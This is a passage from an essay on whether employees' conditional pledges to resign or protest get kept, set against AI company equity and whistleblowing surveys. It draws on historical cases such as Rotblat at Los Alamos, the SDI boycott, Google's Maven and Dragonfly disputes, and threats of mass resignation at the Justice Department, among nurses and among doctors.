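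Under the earlier inequality, an engineer who would lose $16 million by quitting must value a clear conscience at roughly that much to keep even a hard line. But that value also depends on the engineer's wealth. Someone who already owns $20 million in vested shares can live comfortably without another $16 million, and might give up far more money for a clear conscience than a colleague with a mortgage and no savings. The people with the most unvested equity are often the ones who could most easily afford to lose it.

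A lock-up agreement can stop employees from selling even vested shares for a set period after a listing. Unlike vesting, it doesn't take shares away from people who leave. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), directors, officers, staff and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. More shares are released from 15 December, with further blocks over the next year. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), adds that eligible employees could sell at most 10% of their holdings on the first day, while most ordinary staff had to set up a trading plan and wait 60 days. An engineer who resigned this month might therefore have little cash despite holding valuable shares, even if they had given up only the unvested ones.

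Anthropic matches donations of equity, and about half of its employees take part, according to 虎嗅网. An engineer who plans to donate their shares can truthfully say that resigning would take millions from a good cause, and they might find that reason to stay much harder to resist than the prospect of losing the money themselves.

Palazzolo published *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day trading began, and after two weeks of trading it is too early to know. If many employees leave in early 2027, their departures will coincide with the dates when they can sell their shares, so it would be a mistake to read them as a protest without other evidence.

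OpenAI was still unlisted, but it let employees sell shares through organised sales. In October 2025 about 600 of them sold $6.6 billion of stock, as the Chinese technology site 36氪 reports in *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). About 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the other 525 averaged $8.3 million. Only people who had held their shares for two years could sell. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back roughly $7 billion more from current and former employees, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

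These sales make equity less of a reason for long-serving staff to stay, because they can cash out several million dollars and then resign without losing it. If they stay after a trigger, lack of money is a poor explanation. The sales don't help people who joined recently, and their unvested shares have also grown more valuable. The valuation used for the sales rose from $500 billion to $852 billion in ten months, so a block of shares worth $1 million at the start was worth $1.7 million at the end.

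Leaving OpenAI in the first few months now costs employees less. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that the company had dropped its rule that new employees must stay six months before any equity vests. In 2024, OpenAI had also backed away from exit agreements under which departing employees could lose even vested equity.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that a dismissed employee could lose large future payouts. An engineer who keeps a pledge to object publicly without resigning may therefore lose the same unvested shares as one who quits, but only if the company fires them.

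### Surveys of AI company staff

No known survey has asked employees of AI companies whether they have made a conditional pledge, or tracked whether they kept it. Employees' views on the dangers of AI are better documented than what they would do about those dangers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed, alongside a threshold pledge, a survey that would have asked researchers under what circumstances they would act on their concerns.

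The closest survey to this question is by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. AIWI designed the survey with Coventry University. Its listed topics are awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosing them, but not willingness to quit or strike. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results are known so far.

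When results appear, they will cover only the people who chose to answer, which could distort them badly. Suppose 10% of staff would be willing to report a serious danger outside the company, and that these people are five times as likely as their colleagues to fill in a whistleblowing charity's questionnaire. About 36% of respondents would then say they were willing. The results could also understate willingness, if the employees with most to report are too frightened to answer.

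Anonymity makes the sample harder to check. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI relies on where it recruits them, trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and a search for contradictory responses. It also monitors metadata about how people complete the survey, although the same page promises "no metadata collection". An employee worried enough to answer on a private phone might notice the contradiction and stop.

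Interviews with insiders suggest that many employees do not know or trust their company's internal reporting system. Some expect subtle damage to their careers rather than dismissal. These are impressions from people who agreed to talk, so they cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is.

Transformer objected that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI expanded its policy in January 2026, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. A better policy helps employees who have pledged to report a danger, but only if they have read it.

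AIWI also tracked what happened to six named whistleblowers. Three founded organisations that now try to hold AI companies to account, and one still works for the company where they raised concerns. Another won in court but cannot find work. We can't infer from six prominent people what an unknown engineer should expect, since those who suffered most may never have become known. AIWI found sixteen more cases, between March 2025 and February 2026, in which insiders took safety concerns to journalists anonymously. Some of these insiders may have been keeping a private promise, but outsiders had no way to know.

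Anyone who tried to survey pledges properly would face the same difficulty. They would have to ask each employee what would make them leave, wait for it to happen, and then find out who had gone. That requires linking each person's two answers, which a cautious employee wants to avoid. A code known only to the respondent would let people answer again a year later without giving their names, but those who had stayed after the company crossed their line would have the least reason to do so.

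## Scientists and engineers who pledged to refuse military or surveillance work

Scientists and engineers promised to refuse work on weapons and surveillance long before today's AI companies existed, so some of their promises have had decades to be tested. The earliest case, that of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb, involves no promise, but many of them had joined for a reason that disappeared while they were still working on it.

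### The Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos in 1944 with a British team to work on the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes a 1985 essay in which Rotblat explained that he had convinced himself only an Allied bomb could stop Germany from using one, and that he never meant anyone to drop it, even on Germany. As a tripwire, this would be "If Germany can't build a bomb, I will leave." Rotblat seems not to have told anyone so in advance, so his case is evidence about an unstated condition, not a pledge.

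Rotblat's reason for working on the project weakened months before he left. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same essay, he recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarking over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This appalled Rotblat, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. He could also see how slowly the Americans were progressing, which made it unlikely that the Germans would finish first. In an interview in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he was unhappy about the work but stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that they had given up, he quickly asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

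The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could refute it because the agents had invented conversations and put dates on them. The chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and James Chadwick, who led the British team, agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Because his colleagues didn't know his real reason, he could not influence them as the two open rebels had influenced students in the Palermo experiment.

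John Holdren, in an obituary for Science, called Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail (Holdren, in *Retrospective*). Yet Rotblat thought that fear of Germany had been the main motive for many of the others. In conversations before and after he left, he learned several reasons why they stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and these scientists wanted to wait for the test before debating its use. Some thought that a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. But Rotblat thought that all of these people were a minority, and that most scientists at Los Alamos were content to let others decide how to use their work.

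The argument about Japan is the most respectable of these, but anyone who joined Los Alamos when it opened in 1943 could already have made it, because the United States had been at war with Japan for more than a year. Few of them, though, could have known which war would still be going on when the bomb was ready.

Richard Feynman, then a young American physicist, had also joined because the Germans might build a bomb, but he gave a different explanation. Germany surrendered in May 1945, which left him three months to reconsider before the bombing of Hiroshima. In a 1981 BBC interview, printed as *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, he said that Germany's defeat had not prompted him to do so. "I simply didn't think, okay?" he said, and he called it immoral to have forgotten his reason for doing the work.

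Feynman recalled knowing that Germany had lost but not connecting the news with his own reason for being there. He did not describe talking himself into staying, though a memory 36 years old is uncertain evidence of what he thought at the time. An if-then plan is well suited to preventing this kind of lapse. He could have written in 1943, "If Germany surrenders, I will spend an evening deciding whether to go on." He might well have decided to go on, but the plan would have taken him almost no effort.

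None of the five outcomes strictly applies to Rotblat or Feynman, because neither had made a promise, though Rotblat acted like someone keeping one. He later shared the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons, but he wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and couldn't guarantee that he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

### The boycott of "Star Wars" money

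Forty years later, physicists explicitly pledged not to work on a missile defense program. President Ronald Reagan had announced the program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), in 1983. It was a plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space, and its critics called it Star Wars. In 1985 academics at the University of Illinois and Cornell University began collecting scientists' signatures for the pledge. "We pledge neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds," they wrote, in the text reprinted by the American Physical Society (APS).

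The signers were refusing the money from the day they signed, so their pledge did not depend on a later event. The pledge was also fairly clear-cut, since a grant either comes from the SDI office or does not. Grants from another military office for closely related research would be harder to classify.

By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and at 12 of them a majority of the physics faculty had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). By May 1986 it had about 6,500 signers, 3,700 of them faculty members and 2,800 graduate students. They included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, John Kogut, a physicist at Illinois and one of the organisers, told reporters (Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*). Nearly 7,000 people eventually signed, including 21 Nobel laureates,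 according to Kogut in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*.

Petitions attract people with strong views, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of SDI, paid for a telephone survey of 549 physicists chosen at random from the APS membership. They opposed SDI by nearly two to one, the American Institute of Physics reported in its magazine (AIP 1986), so the signers evidently weren't a fringe. But if roughly two-thirds of physicists opposed the programme and 57% of those in the top departments signed, then most opponents in those departments probably signed too. Such a large share of sympathisers rarely accepts a real sacrifice, which suggests that many of them gave up little by signing.

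James Ionson, chief scientist at the SDI office, said that the vast majority of the signers worked in fields that had nothing to do with the programme. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a cosmologist who turns down money for missile defence does give up very little, and much less than someone who designs lasers.

The boycott also had no realistic chance of leaving the programme short of scientists, because the SDI office could replace each signer with almost no difficulty. An SDI spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the office had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10% of them. It could have lost 2,700 of those proposals and still spent its money, though probably on worse research. Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who spoke for the campaign, conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

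The pledge was mainly a way to argue against SDI in public, rather than to starve the programme. The organisers wrote in it that the government wanted prestigious universities to take part because their names would help it win support in Congress, and the campaign sought to withhold those names. *Interface with the Public*, an APS teaching discussion of the pledge, points out that scientists who only wanted to avoid the money could have refused it silently. Kogut believed that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress, though as an organiser he was not a neutral judge. The government did not give way in 1986, and research continued.

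Neither the SDI office's count of proposals nor the organisers' count of signatures shows whether anyone signed the pledge and then applied for money. A historian could find out by comparing the names on the pledge with the office's grant records. The graduate students would be the most interesting group to trace, because they signed before most of them needed a grant or a permanent job. Signers who could never have won SDI money belong under *never tested*, but the laser physicists can't be classified until someone makes that comparison.

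Jack Ruina, an engineer, had deep concerns about SDI but objected to the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he urged extreme caution about putting pressure on colleagues. His objection is awkward for anyone who wants pledges to work, because a public pledge gets much of its force from what colleagues will think. In a department where most professors have signed, a junior physicist may sign to get along with them. The pledge gains a signature, but that physicist has a weaker reason to turn down a grant five years later in another city.

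### The Never Again pledge

Technology workers made a broader promise in December 2016, a month after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. During the campaign, Trump had talked about a database of Muslims and about deporting millions of people. Leigh Honeywell, a security manager at the software company Slack, helped draft the "Never Again" pledge after a meeting of worried engineers. Its name is a reference to the Holocaust. The organisers published it the day before executives from Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and other companies met Trump at Trump Tower. It had about 60 signatures at first and nearly 3,000 when it closed, according to the American Civil Liberties Union.

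The signers refused to help build government databases that would target people by race, religion or national origin, or to "facilitate mass deportations". If they found their own organisation misusing data in a way they considered illegal or unethical, they promised to work first with colleagues and leaders to correct it. If that failed, they would speak out publicly and blow the whistle responsibly. Signers with the authority to do so would use every legal defence to stop the misuse. Those without that authority promised to resign "rather than comply" if their organisations forced them to take part.

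This is one of the clearest promises to resign by a large group of technology workers, but its conditions are narrow. Before the pledge requires resignation, a signer has to discover the misuse, judge it wrong, fail to stop it, lack the authority to block it, and then be ordered to help. Suppose that 28 of 2,800 signers work on systems that an immigration agency uses, and that half of them persuade their managers to stop the misuse or move to another team. Only 14 people then have to choose between resigning and breaking the pledge. The other 2,786, including any who work on the same company's advertising systems, can keep their jobs without breaking it, even if their company does exactly what they feared.

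In *About the pledge organizers*, neveragain.tech's organisers explain that they chose specific actions over vague principles, and checked signatures by hand, because empty gestures can take the place of real action. They also believed that people are more likely to carry out a decision they have made public. The experiments with promises give this some support, though less when the text is ready-made, as it was here.

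Neveragain.tech's organisers did more to verify signatures than to enforce the pledge. More than 2,500 people signed in a week, and the organisers stopped publishing names because checking them was exhausting the volunteers. Their *Where to go from here* called the pledge a "personal, individual commitment" and invited others to help hold signers to it. This left enforcement to friends and colleagues, who would have to know what the signer was working on.

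Apple, Google and Uber responded within days, each saying that it would not help build a Muslim registry. The ACLU, which had hired Honeywell by the time it commented, credited the activism and also mentioned growing public pressure on chief executives. The companies were giving up little, since nobody is known to have asked them to build such a registry. On 23 December 2016 the Obama administration removed the regulations behind an older registration system for certain foreign visitors, so the next administration could not simply switch that system back on. The signers' promise was never tested over the registry.

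A dispute at GitHub over immigration enforcement came much closer to testing such a pledge. In 2019 GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that provides tools for storing and sharing code, had a $200,000 contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. On 9 October employees published an open letter arguing that the contract made the company complicit in human rights abuses. Managers replied that cutting ICE off might hurt immigrants, because the agency's poor technology led to lost case files and to the wrong people being deported, according to Los Angeles Times' *GitHub is trying to quell employee anger over its ICE contract* (2019). By mid-November at least five employees had quit over it, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *At least five employees quit GitHub over its contract with ICE* (2019).

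Nothing indicates that any of the five had signed the 2016 pledge. For a GitHub employee who had, the outcome would be *trigger disputed*. Providing general-purpose software to ICE might count as facilitating mass deportations, or it might be too remote from them. The managers' reply also gave any signer who wanted to stay a humane reason to do so. It is also unclear whether the resignation clause would have applied, because a GitHub engineer could have kept improving the product for all its customers without ever receiving an order about ICE.

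In February 2026, more than 900 Google employees signed a petition demanding that the company cut its ties with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, after the fatal shootings of two US citizens in Minneapolis (Bloomberg Government's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026)). Workers at several companies signed a separate letter, under the name ICEout.tech, demanding that their chief executives cancel all contracts with ICE, publicly condemn its violence, and call the White House to ask that the agency leave US cities (TechRepublic's *Hundreds of Tech Workers to CEOs*).

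All three demands were for executives to act, whereas the 2016 signers had said what they would do themselves. In Tech Workers Coalition's *Corporate targets for tech worker activism against ICE* (2026), organisers who favour harder pressure say that earlier campaigns won little partly because people believed in technology companies' professed liberal values and so relied on polite requests. They also mention waves of layoffs, which may help explain the newer letter's wording, since promising to resign is more frightening when jobs are scarce.

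The names of the 2016 signers are public, many with an employer listed, so a researcher could still find those who later worked for companies with ICE contracts and ask what they were assigned to do. No known study has done this. A list of signers who stayed at such companies would not be enough, because most of them would not have broken the pledge.

### Project Maven

In 2017 Google became a subcontractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Most employees learned of it only in early 2018, when a colleague wrote about it on an internal network. Executives said the work was defensive, but many staff feared it would make drone strikes deadlier and lead to more military contracts, according to *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019). A group of them wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the work.

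Nearly 4,000 people had signed the letter by May 2018, when about a dozen Google employees resigned in protest against the company's Pentagon contract (Gizmodo's *Google employees resign in protest against Pentagon contract* (2018)). That is about 3 resignations for every 1,000 signers. The letter eventually drew nearly 5,000 signatures, far more than the "hundreds" that Fortune reporter Nolan mentioned in the opening of her 2026 article.

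That ratio does not measure broken promises, because the signers asked Google to drop the contract and adopt a policy against military work but said nothing about leaving. The dozen who left are not known to have said beforehand what would make them quit. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have supported later stages of Maven, quit over the project. She told Kowitt that learning of this connection felt like "such a betrayal". She left on principle, but she is not known to have pledged to, so her case can't be counted as a kept pledge. The ratio is useful mainly as a warning against using signatures to predict resignations.

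The protesters also applied pressure by raising Maven every week at the company's all-hands meeting, keeping a count of the colleagues who had quit over it, and handing out stickers. A few went on "interview strikes", refusing to help recruit new staff. Like other refusals that employees can repeat, an interview strike may be a more believable threat than resignation. It also affects recruitment, which is a sensitive area for a company.

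In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons. The company had given way on the main demand, though it let the contract run out instead of cancelling it at once. Pichai later played down the protest, saying "We don't run the company by referendum" and that he had listened to people who worked on AI. The protest may still have influenced him. Google could replace most of the people who signed the letter, but the AI researchers among them were scarce. Even if Pichai listened only to those researchers, he would still have been responding to employees he needed to keep.

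*Employer gave way* describes the Maven campaign reasonably well, even though it involved no known pledge to resign. The success was temporary, as Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles in February 2025. By 2026 a similar protest would have been harder to organise. Laura Nolan said the company had since shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists, and that layoffs had weakened employees' position.

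### Dragonfly and the strike fund

Two months after Google gave up Maven, journalists revealed that it was building a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist in Toronto, spent a month trying to find out what the company would and would not censor, then resigned, as he wrote in The Intercept (2018). He believed he was the sixth or seventh person to leave over the project, and found it "incredible how little solidarity there is on this". An internal list of those who left had seven names, while more than 1,700 employees had signed a letter demanding more ethical oversight, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google employees are quitting over the company’s secretive China search project*.

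Poulson also told The Intercept (2018) that he had not waited for Google to launch the product because by then he would have "no chance of changing that decision", whereas resigning earlier might have some influence. This is a good argument against a common tripwire, a promise to resign if the company launches something. If the threat fails, the employee leaves too late to influence the decision. An earlier trigger, such as "if managers have not told me by 1 September what we will refuse to censor", avoids that problem, but the employee may give up a job over a product that never appears. Google never launched Dragonfly, and it is impossible to say whether Poulson's resignation helped to stop it or was unnecessary.

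Poulson told Kowitt that Google had offered to overlook his politics if he ever wanted to come back, as long as he did not speak to the press. Someone who pledges to resign without saying whether they will explain why in public could accept such an offer and still keep the pledge.

Liz Fong-Jones, a Google engineer who had helped with the Never Again pledge, came closest to setting a clear condition for quitting in advance. She had threatened to quit on 1 February 2019 if the company did not make significant policy changes. On 29 November 2018, new reports claimed that executives had kept Google's privacy and security staff at a distance from Dragonfly. She wrote that if those teams could not do their jobs, it would be another sign that resigning on 1 February was right for her (The Register, 2018).

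The same day, she asked colleagues to consider what they would do if Google crossed a "red line", meaning that an executive overruled the privacy and security review of a launch, or that members of the privacy and security teams reported being coerced into approving one. *Google employees raise more than $100,000 in pledges for strike fund* (2018) reproduces her message. She suggested a fund for strikers and for people who resigned together, particularly those on H-1B visas, and offered to match the first $100,000. Nineteen current employees and two former ones pledged $115,000 within hours, according to *Momentum for Google employee strike builds* (2018).

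The condition for the strike was more clear-cut than her own condition for leaving, because approval in a review is either given or not. The reviewers were best placed to notice an abuse, but they would have had to risk their jobs to reveal it. The donors promised money rather than their own resignations. More than 600 employees had signed an open letter against Dragonfly around that time (*More Than 600 Google Employees Are Demanding an End to Project Dragonfly*, 2018), but they had not agreed to strike.

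Google responded to the open letter by saying that its work on search in China was exploratory and not close to a launch (Gizmodo). By the end of December it had told everyone on Dragonfly that they would move to other work, and it later said it had no plans to launch search in China. The strike threat counts as *never tested* because Google never launched the product, and so never overruled a review to launch it. *Employer gave way* is also defensible, because the company dropped the project within about a month of the threat. But human rights groups, senators and Google's own staff had been criticising Dragonfly since the summer, and nobody outside the company can say how much the fund influenced the decision.

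Fong-Jones left in early 2019, close to the date she had named. Her main complaint by then was Google's response to a walkout on 1 November, in which 20,000 employees protested its handling of sexual harassment. The company had refused to put a workers' representative on its board. Colin McMillen, another engineer who thought the response inadequate, left in February.

Her pledge counts as *kept*, and it is the clearest example among the technology workers. She had given a date and a condition in public, had said that leaving would cost her half a million dollars in stock options, and then left. Her decision is more impressive because the condition was open to interpretation. Google had by then dropped both Maven and Dragonfly and had begun to limit forced arbitration, under which employees had to settle disputes privately instead of in court. Someone who wanted to keep the options could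 have called those changes significant. She had another job to go to and was exhausted, so principle was probably not her only reason. In her farewell post she wrote that she was putting her health first, according to Packt's *I can no longer bail out a raft with a teaspoon*.

Fong-Jones donated $100,000, which Google had paid her when she left, to support colleagues who might face retaliation for organising. She later set up the Solidarity Fund with Coworker.org, a group that helps employees organise. Fortune (2022) reported that by January 2022 the fund had raised nearly $550,000 and paid out $140,000 to 56 people at technology companies. That is an average of $2,500 each, which might cover a month's rent for someone who had lost their income, but is only 0.5% of what Fong-Jones said she would lose by resigning.

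## Officials, health workers and reservists who threatened to leave together

Fong-Jones named a date and left more or less alone. Officials, nurses, doctors and soldiers have more often threatened to leave in groups, and some of them later testified about what they had said and done. A few of these threats stopped the employer within hours or days. In other cases people left and the employer carried on.

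### Three disputes at the US Justice Department

In March 2004 the White House wanted to renew a secret surveillance programme, parts of which the Justice Department considered illegal. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the programme in his place. President George W. Bush renewed it anyway on 11 March. Comey wrote a resignation letter, intending to leave the next day. At about 1:30 that night FBI director Robert Mueller drafted a letter by hand, saying he would have to resign if the president ordered the FBI to keep taking part without further legal advice from the attorney general.

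Nobody resigned that week. Comey told senators that Ashcroft's chief of staff had begged him to wait until Ashcroft was well enough to resign with everyone else (WUSF, 2007). On 12 March Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush, and Mueller said he was considering resigning. Five days later Bush changed the programme and stopped the activities that the department thought had no legal basis.

The outcome is *employer gave way*, though for several days the officials would have seemed to have broken their promise. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Kathleen Clark, 2021) describes a threat to resign if Bush renewed the programme, but the officials wrote their letters after he had renewed it. On 15 March the programme was still running and all of them were still at work. Waiting for Ashcroft was a sensible way to give their resignations more impact. But his doctors did not clear him to work until 31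 March, and an official who wanted to stay could have used the same delay as an excuse.

The threat may have worked partly by giving Bush new information. Comey had the impression that nobody had fully told the president about the legal objections, although his staff had known of them for weeks. Learning that the head of the FBI might quit over the programme would also have shown Bush how serious the objections were. An AI company's chief executive is less likely to be surprised, because chief executives read the same internal arguments as everyone else at the company.

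The second dispute came on Sunday 3 January 2021, with 17 days left in Donald Trump's first term. Trump was about to replace the acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, with Jeffrey Clark, who wanted to send Georgia a letter casting doubt on its election result. That afternoon Rosen's deputy, Richard Donoghue, called most of the Justice Department's assistant attorneys general together by phone and asked what they would do if it happened. According to his testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, he told them they could take a few minutes to think. The head of the civil rights division immediately said he would not stay, and the others followed in turn. Donoghue had asked one of them, the head of the national security division, to remain in his post whatever happened.

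At the White House that evening, Trump asked what he had to lose. Donoghue replied that he would resign immediately, that every assistant attorney general would leave within hours, and that hundreds more people might follow within days. Trump asked Steven Engel, another senior official, whether he would resign too. After Engel said he would and warned that Jeffrey Clark would be left "leading a graveyard", Trump dropped the plan.

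The White House counsel told investigators that Engel's answer was the turning point. The officials had also spent more than two hours arguing that Jeffrey Clark was incompetent and that the plan would fail, so the threat does not fully explain the outcome. Still, the threat was well suited to work, because it concerned a single act that Trump had not yet completed and he could question the people making it. They had also committed themselves aloud in front of one another, much as the two rebels in the Palermo experiment refused aloud in front of the student. By asking one man to stay, Donoghue avoided leaving national security unattended.

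The officials were also offering to give up only about two weeks' salary, since political appointees expect to lose their jobs when a president leaves office. Rosen told the committee that he would have welcomed "17 days vacation" if Trump had merely wanted to replace him with Donoghue. The officials deserve credit for refusing, but an engineer with $900,000 in unvested equity would have far more to lose.

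A similar threat failed in February 2025. Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. In a letter to the attorney general dated 12 February, two days after the order, she signalled that she would resign if the department did not reconsider, according to the Washington Examiner's *Manhattan US attorney and DOJ officials resign after order to drop* (2025). The letter is reprinted as *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon* (2025). She resigned the next day. Two senior officials in Washington who oversaw corruption cases also resigned, and three of their prosecutors left, the ABA Journal reported. Hours later another prosecutor wrote of the motion to dismiss the case that "it was never going to be me" who filed it (Good Morning America).

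The department eventually found a lawyer to sign, and a judge dismissed the case in April. Three more prosecutors then resigned (*Three more prosecutors resign in aftermath of dismissal of case*, 2025), bringing the total to at least ten departures. ABA Journal's *3 Eric Adams prosecutors won't confess 'wrongdoing when there was none,'* quotes their refusal to "express regret and admit some wrongdoing" by their office. Sassoon's threat counts as *kept*, although she made it only a day before she resigned. The others aren't known to have said in advance what would make them leave.

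The main difference between 2021 and 2025 is how many people the employer needed. Donoghue could tell Trump that Jeffrey Clark would never get a department of 115,000 people to carry out nationwide investigations within days. To drop the Adams case, the department needed only one lawyer's signature and a judge's consent, so ten refusals could not stop it. The resignations may still have done some good. The department wanted to be able to revive the charges, which would have given it a hold over the mayor, but the judge ruled that out. He had the prosecutors' letters when he ruled, though he might have ruled the same way without them.

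At an AI company, a few executives and lawyers can sign a military contract, but training a new model takes hundreds of specialists over many months. All else being equal, a pledge to stop work on a model should therefore be harder for the company to get around than a pledge to resign over a contract.

### How often officials resign in protest

Attorney General Elliot Richardson had promised the Senate Judiciary Committee that he would not fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, without cause. When President Richard Nixon ordered him to fire Cox in 1973, Richardson resigned, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The next in line, Robert Bork, fired Cox. Bork later told Congress that he had no special commitments to the Senate, and that he feared the department would fall into chaos if he left too. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both advised him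 to stay.

Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, argues that admirers have made too much of Richardson's principles. Richardson was keeping a personal promise, and in the week before he resigned he had helped press Cox to accept compromises that would have limited the investigation. His case suggests that a specific promise to a named audience can bind someone whose objection to the act itself is fairly mild. But this is only one case, and the whole country was watching him.

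Shapiro was reviewing *Resignation in Protest* (1975), in which Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck tallied how senior officials left office in the twentieth century. Of the American officials who resigned, 8.7% did so in protest, meaning they criticised the government publicly and by name at some point from six months before leaving to two years after. The share in Britain was 53.8%.

| What happened to those who resigned | Protested | Left quietly |
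|---|---|---|
| US: later held an equal or higher post | 3% | 20% |
| US: returned to government at all | 11.8% | 35.8% |
| Britain: later held an equal or higher post | 45.2% | 41.7% |

Weisband and Franck thought that British ministers protest more than American officials because they keep their seats in Parliament when they resign, which gives them a platform and a way back into office that American officials lack. The figures fit that explanation but can't prove it. Shapiro asks whether protesters stayed out of government because someone was punishing them, because another party had won power, or because they no longer wanted a post. The count also leaves out officials who objected to a policy and stayed, so the 8.7% figure doesn't measure how many people act on their objections.

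Kathleen Clark found more than a hundred resignations on principle during Trump's first term. Of these, 55 were from full-time jobs and 87 from part-time positions, mostly on advisory boards. A company director who leaves an advisory council loses very little. She thinks the total is much higher than under earlier presidents but knows of no comparable list for them. For Trump's second term, *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, a count by the watchdog group CREW, reports 72 officials who left after being told to do something they thought illegal or contrary to their oath. Departures can also spread within an office. Six veteran federal prosecutors in Minnesota resigned in January 2026, and by early February eight more lawyers had left or said they would, according to a newspaper report quoted by the Revolving Door Project.

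None of these lists records who had set a condition for leaving beforehand, but at least one person recommended setting one. After the 2016 election Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official, encouraged young conservatives to join the new administration if they kept a signed, undated letter of resignation in their desks. Five days later he withdrew the advice and told them not to join. Nobody knows how many people wrote such letters, or how many never submitted them.

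Erica Newland's case shows how a person can stay in a job without ever deciding that the line at which they would quit has moved. She stayed at the Justice Department as a lawyer to narrow Trump's executive orders and make them less harmful. She came to fear she was doing more harm than good, because her corrections made the orders easier to defend in court. She eventually left, and later concluded that she and her colleagues should have withheld their work entirely.

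### Nurses in Finland and trainee doctors in South Korea

Finnish nurses made the most carefully organised threat of any group discussed here. In October 2007 their union, Tehy, rejected a pay offer and announced that about 13,000 members were ready to resign, effective 19 November. It wanted a 24% rise over two and a half years. Each nurse had to decide individually, and those who resigned would have less job security than strikers. Eurofound's *Nurses’ union rejects pay offer and calls for industrial action* (2007) reports that, to protect them, Tehy insisted that nobody would return until the employers had taken everyone back. Finland's shortage of nurses made that demand realistic.

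The prime minister said there was no extra money. On 16 November parliament passed an emergency law allowing the authorities to order health workers back even after they had resigned (Eurofound's *Controversy over law restricting right to strike in healthcare sector* (2008)). Each order could last a week and be renewed, and workers who disobeyed could be fined, according to *The President of the Republic Ratified the Patient Safety Act* from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health. Two days later, on the last evening before the deadline, the two sides settled. The agreement cancelled more than 12,000 resignations and raised pay by 22% to 28% over four years, according to EPSU's *Nurses' mass resignations avoided as union signs deal*.

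The union won less than the percentages suggest, because it had asked for the money sooner. It demanded about 9% a year and settled for between 5% and 6.4%. Other municipal unions had accepted 11% in total, so the nurses still did well. In 2022, when Finland passed another law to restrict action by health workers, nursing unions again considered mass resignation, and STTK's *The new controversial Patient Security Act limits the right to strike* (2022) called the 2007 threat a success.

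It is not known how many of the 12,000 would have stayed away once the orders arrived. South Korea's trainee doctors did carry out their threat. In January 2024 their association said that 86% of about 4,200 trainees who answered a poll would take collective action if the government admitted more students to medical school. On 6 February the government announced that it would raise annual admissions by 2,000, from 3,058. Trainees at the largest hospitals agreed to stop work on 20 February. The health ministry said that by early March about 12,000 of the country's roughly 13,000 trainees had left their posts.

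This is an exception to the experiments, in which far fewer people refused than had said they would. The poll was not a random sample, but the trainees' forecast was, if anything, too low. They had reason to expect to win, because a doctors' strike in 2020 had made the government shelve a smaller increase. Almost everyone they worked with was leaving, too. Some of the pressure to join them was ugly, and police later arrested a trainee on suspicion of circulating a blacklist of doctors who had kept working.

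The government told the trainees to return by the end of February or face suspended licences and possible prosecution, but few did. In July it dropped the suspensions because punishing thousands of doctors would have made the shortage worse. A large group can therefore give its members protection from retaliation that someone who resigns alone doesn't have.

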